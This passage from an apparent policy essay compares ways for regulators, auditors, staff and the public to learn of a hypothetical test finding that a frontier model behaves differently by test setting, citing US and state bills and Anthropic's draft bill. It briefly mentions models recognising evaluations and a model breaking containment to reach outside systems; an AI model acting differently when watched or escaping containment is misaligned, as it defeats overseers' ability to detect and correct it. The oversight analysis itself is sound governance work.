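If the developer's office is the sole route, the team's managers and lawyers hear about the result within days. Overseers hear only what the office decides to tell them, perhaps in one sentence of the report that accompanies the model's release. If the company never releases the model, they may hear nothing. Any executive above the team can block the finding without outsiders knowing it existed. But the company has time to repeat the test with tasks of equal difficulty, so outsiders don't spend a month investigating a false alarm.

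A legislature can keep that office and add reporting duties, as California has. The finding probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it came from a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. It might appear in the company's quarterly summary of risks from internal use, so the state could learn of it within about three months. However, the office could write only that some results varied with the test setting and that work continues, which would be true but would tell an official almost nothing. A law could prevent this by requiring the company to report the two rates and whether staff disagree about them.

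Evaluators or inspectors with direct access don't have to wait for a summary. They can find the result in the company's records or hear about it from the team, question people on both sides and repeat the test themselves. Under a closed list of permitted redactions, the company may remove only certain kinds of information from the evaluators' report, such as unpublished training methods. The public could learn the two rates within weeks without seeing the transcripts. The company can slow this down by refusing access, though the evaluators can report the refusal. The evaluators might also fail to report the finding, either because they miss it or because they accept the company's assurance that it means little.

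Where the law protects direct contact between staff and overseers, a researcher who sees a worrying result can phone the regulator the same afternoon. She can describe the result without sending the transcripts. Her managers can't lawfully stop her, though she may be too afraid to call. The regulator hears quickly but gets only one side of a technical argument, so it should also call colleagues who disagree with her. The law protects them too. The public learns nothing unless the regulator publishes something.

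Finally, developers could be required to send all their test records to a public authority. The authority would have the transcripts on the day the test ended, but might not read them for months. Even OpenAI had to spend heavily to review its own agents' records, and an authority would have several companies' records to search. The company could keep the finding from the authority only by not running the test. The authority's managers could keep the finding from the public, either to protect national security or to avoid admitting that they had overlooked it.

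### How each design can fail

| Design | Suppression | Delay | Leakage | Error | Deference to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's office only | Easy, and outsiders can't detect it | As long as the firm likes | Least | Firm can check its results, but nobody checks the firm | Overseers have only the firm's account |
| Office plus reporting duties | Easy for anything the duty doesn't cover | Up to the deadline | Low | Summaries can hide doubts | High, unless officials can demand data |
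| Evaluators with a closed redaction list | Harder | Weeks to months | Moderate | Lowest, if evaluators are competent | High if the firm can replace them |
| Protected direct contact | Hard, if staff trust the law | Least | Depends what staff send | Highest at first | Low, because staff can contradict the firm |
| Authority receives everything | Hard for the firm, easy for the authority | Quick to receive, slow to understand | Most serious | Depends on the authority's expertise | Moderate, because officials need the firm to explain the data |

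Legislators can combine these designs, but combining them helps less if they fail for the same reasons. Suppose evaluators miss 40 per cent of important findings and staff fail to report 70 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, overseers miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent. But a company that makes its staff afraid to talk to the regulator will probably make them afraid to talk to the evaluators too. If staff also keep quiet about every finding the evaluators miss, overseers miss 40 per cent, the same as with evaluators alone.

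### What should developers share, and with whom?

In June 2025, METR published a preliminary list of technical questions that developers could answer about their models' risks. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers could share the answers with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that disclosure might leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks.

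In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom were then at Google DeepMind, propose matching information to recipients. Only governments would receive details of training methods and computing power. Governments and independent experts would receive safety test results and information about incidents and safeguards, as would other developers that shared their own.

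The invented finding is hard to sort this way, because the two rates describe a risk while the transcripts reveal a training method. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and don't propose a precise boundary. Someone would still have to decide which parts of the evidence an independent expert could see.

The April 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues would probably reveal the finding. They want developers to disclose how internal models score on tests of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers would also disclose how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Auditors and regulators could see some sensitive facts before the public did.

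Both proposals still rely mainly on the developer to answer honestly. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices concerning. A company with concerning practices therefore has the strongest reason to answer vaguely.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the closest US proposal to an authority that receives everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for giving the government the awareness it needs to act. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for overseeing AI, so it would help legislators more than the public.

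### Laws about auditors

California legislators have proposed two ways to regulate auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make auditors easier to identify but wouldn't ensure that they are competent.

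Illinois' SB 315 is closer to the design that adds duties to the developer's office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as part of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. A Massachusetts bill would require outside evaluations every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic has split from other technology firms over the bill.

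The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These auditors could see unredacted records and question staff, and their work would cover models that developers use only internally.

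The auditors would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the wording before officials read it. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

If the auditors in the invented case decided that the finding overturned an earlier favourable conclusion, they would have seven days to send a supplementary report. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the department could know within a week of that decision while the public waited up to seven months.

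The developer would still choose its auditors, and the bill doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one. The department could revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence from the industry or approved models that turned out not to be safe enough. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, though the bill also protects them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Even a strict auditor needs a standard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a similar plan from OpenAI relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. In the invented case, there is no accepted standard for how large a gap between the two rates is dangerous. The auditors could report the gap accurately and still have little basis for telling the company to stop using the model.

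The FRONTIER Act gives staff less than it gives auditors. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a serious incident, but the department would have to review only reports from developers. The July text also lacks the whistleblower protections in the June draft, though another bill split from that draft may include them.

Under the July bill, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside evaluation or incident reporting. Their attorneys general could instead opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the rules. The June draft would have blocked state laws on more subjects, but only for three years, while the July bill's restrictions have no expiry date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed,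 but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged that its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

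Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that the draft would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. The critics are right that states would lose these powers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists similar state rules that the bill would override, but adds that developers would have federal duties on the same subjects.

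*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said states would keep their whistleblower laws, and courts could still hold developers liable under state common law. He argued that common federal standards make sense for incident reports and public disclosure of testing. He also said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states still had a role in setting standards for evaluators.

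Cimino also said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement might have covered the Medicare breach in Australia, which California's law probably did not cover.

His reply partly answers the complaint about evaluators, but it confirms that Anthropic wants federal rules on disclosure and incidents to replace state ones. In June the company had said Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the draft is weaker than that framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

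*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Bores and other critics of the draft, as well as Bullock, who is more positive. Bullock thinks the draft gives auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does, and he likes that developers must employ them continuously. But the draft has no licensing, so he expects auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent developers from shopping around for evaluators.

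On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

### Who should settle a disputed redaction?

Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the company makes the final decision and METR can object in public. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. If another official challenged a redaction, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report in private.

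In the invented case, the company could remove the transcripts as trade secrets. It might also try to remove the two rates, arguing that the test is a risk-prevention mechanism and that publishing its results would show what the company watches for. A reviewer who had read the whole report could let the company withhold the transcripts but require it to publish the rates.

However, only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction. Congress should add the auditors to that list, because they know best what is missing. The Under Secretary may also be a poor judge of some disputes, because an official who ignored a warning has a reason to agree later that it should stay secret.

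A judge would be more independent but slower, and would need technical help. Evaluators could make the decision, but they wouldn't be harmed if a rival copied the training method. A small panel of technical experts with no financial ties to developers would probably work better, with appeals to a court that could read the evidence in private.

The redacted information should stay hidden during the panel's review. That gives the company a reason to stall, so the panel would need a short deadline. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the company justified them again, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge by then.

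### Could the government misuse or leak what it receives?

Anthropic has particular reason to worry about giving officials more power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced the company to suspend two models in June, and that it restored access on 1 July. Wiblin criticises the draft bill but accepts that hostile officials would probably use any discretion to extract political concessions from the company. In the invented case, an official could use the finding to shut down a company he disliked and ignore the same finding at a company he favoured.

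This is a better argument for limiting the power to halt models than for keeping officials ignorant. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to notify congressional committees within three days. If those committees could also read the auditors' reports, they could see whether the Secretary treated similar findings differently.

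Officials can also abuse information without stopping a model, for example by passing it to a favoured rival or publishing only what embarrasses the company. Sending reports to several bodies makes selective publication easier to expose and prevents one official from burying a warning. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, ask the court to stop a dangerous model. But each new recipient could also leak the reports.

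Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs strong information security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. They expect that developing these will take governments significant time and talent. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to some reports to officials who need them and exempt the auditors' reports from public records requests. The exemption would protect trade secrets, but, like the secrecy of bank examinations, it could also hide warnings that officials had ignored.

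Government offices will probably leak sometimes, but information isn't perfectly safe with private recipients or developers either. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI, which had the most reason to protect its own secrets, found a recorder in its executive conference room.

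Officials can also reduce the risk by taking less material away from the company. In the invented case, they could read the transcripts on a secure computer there and leave with only the two rates and their own notes. The training method would then stay in the building, but the company might be able to see which files the officials had opened.
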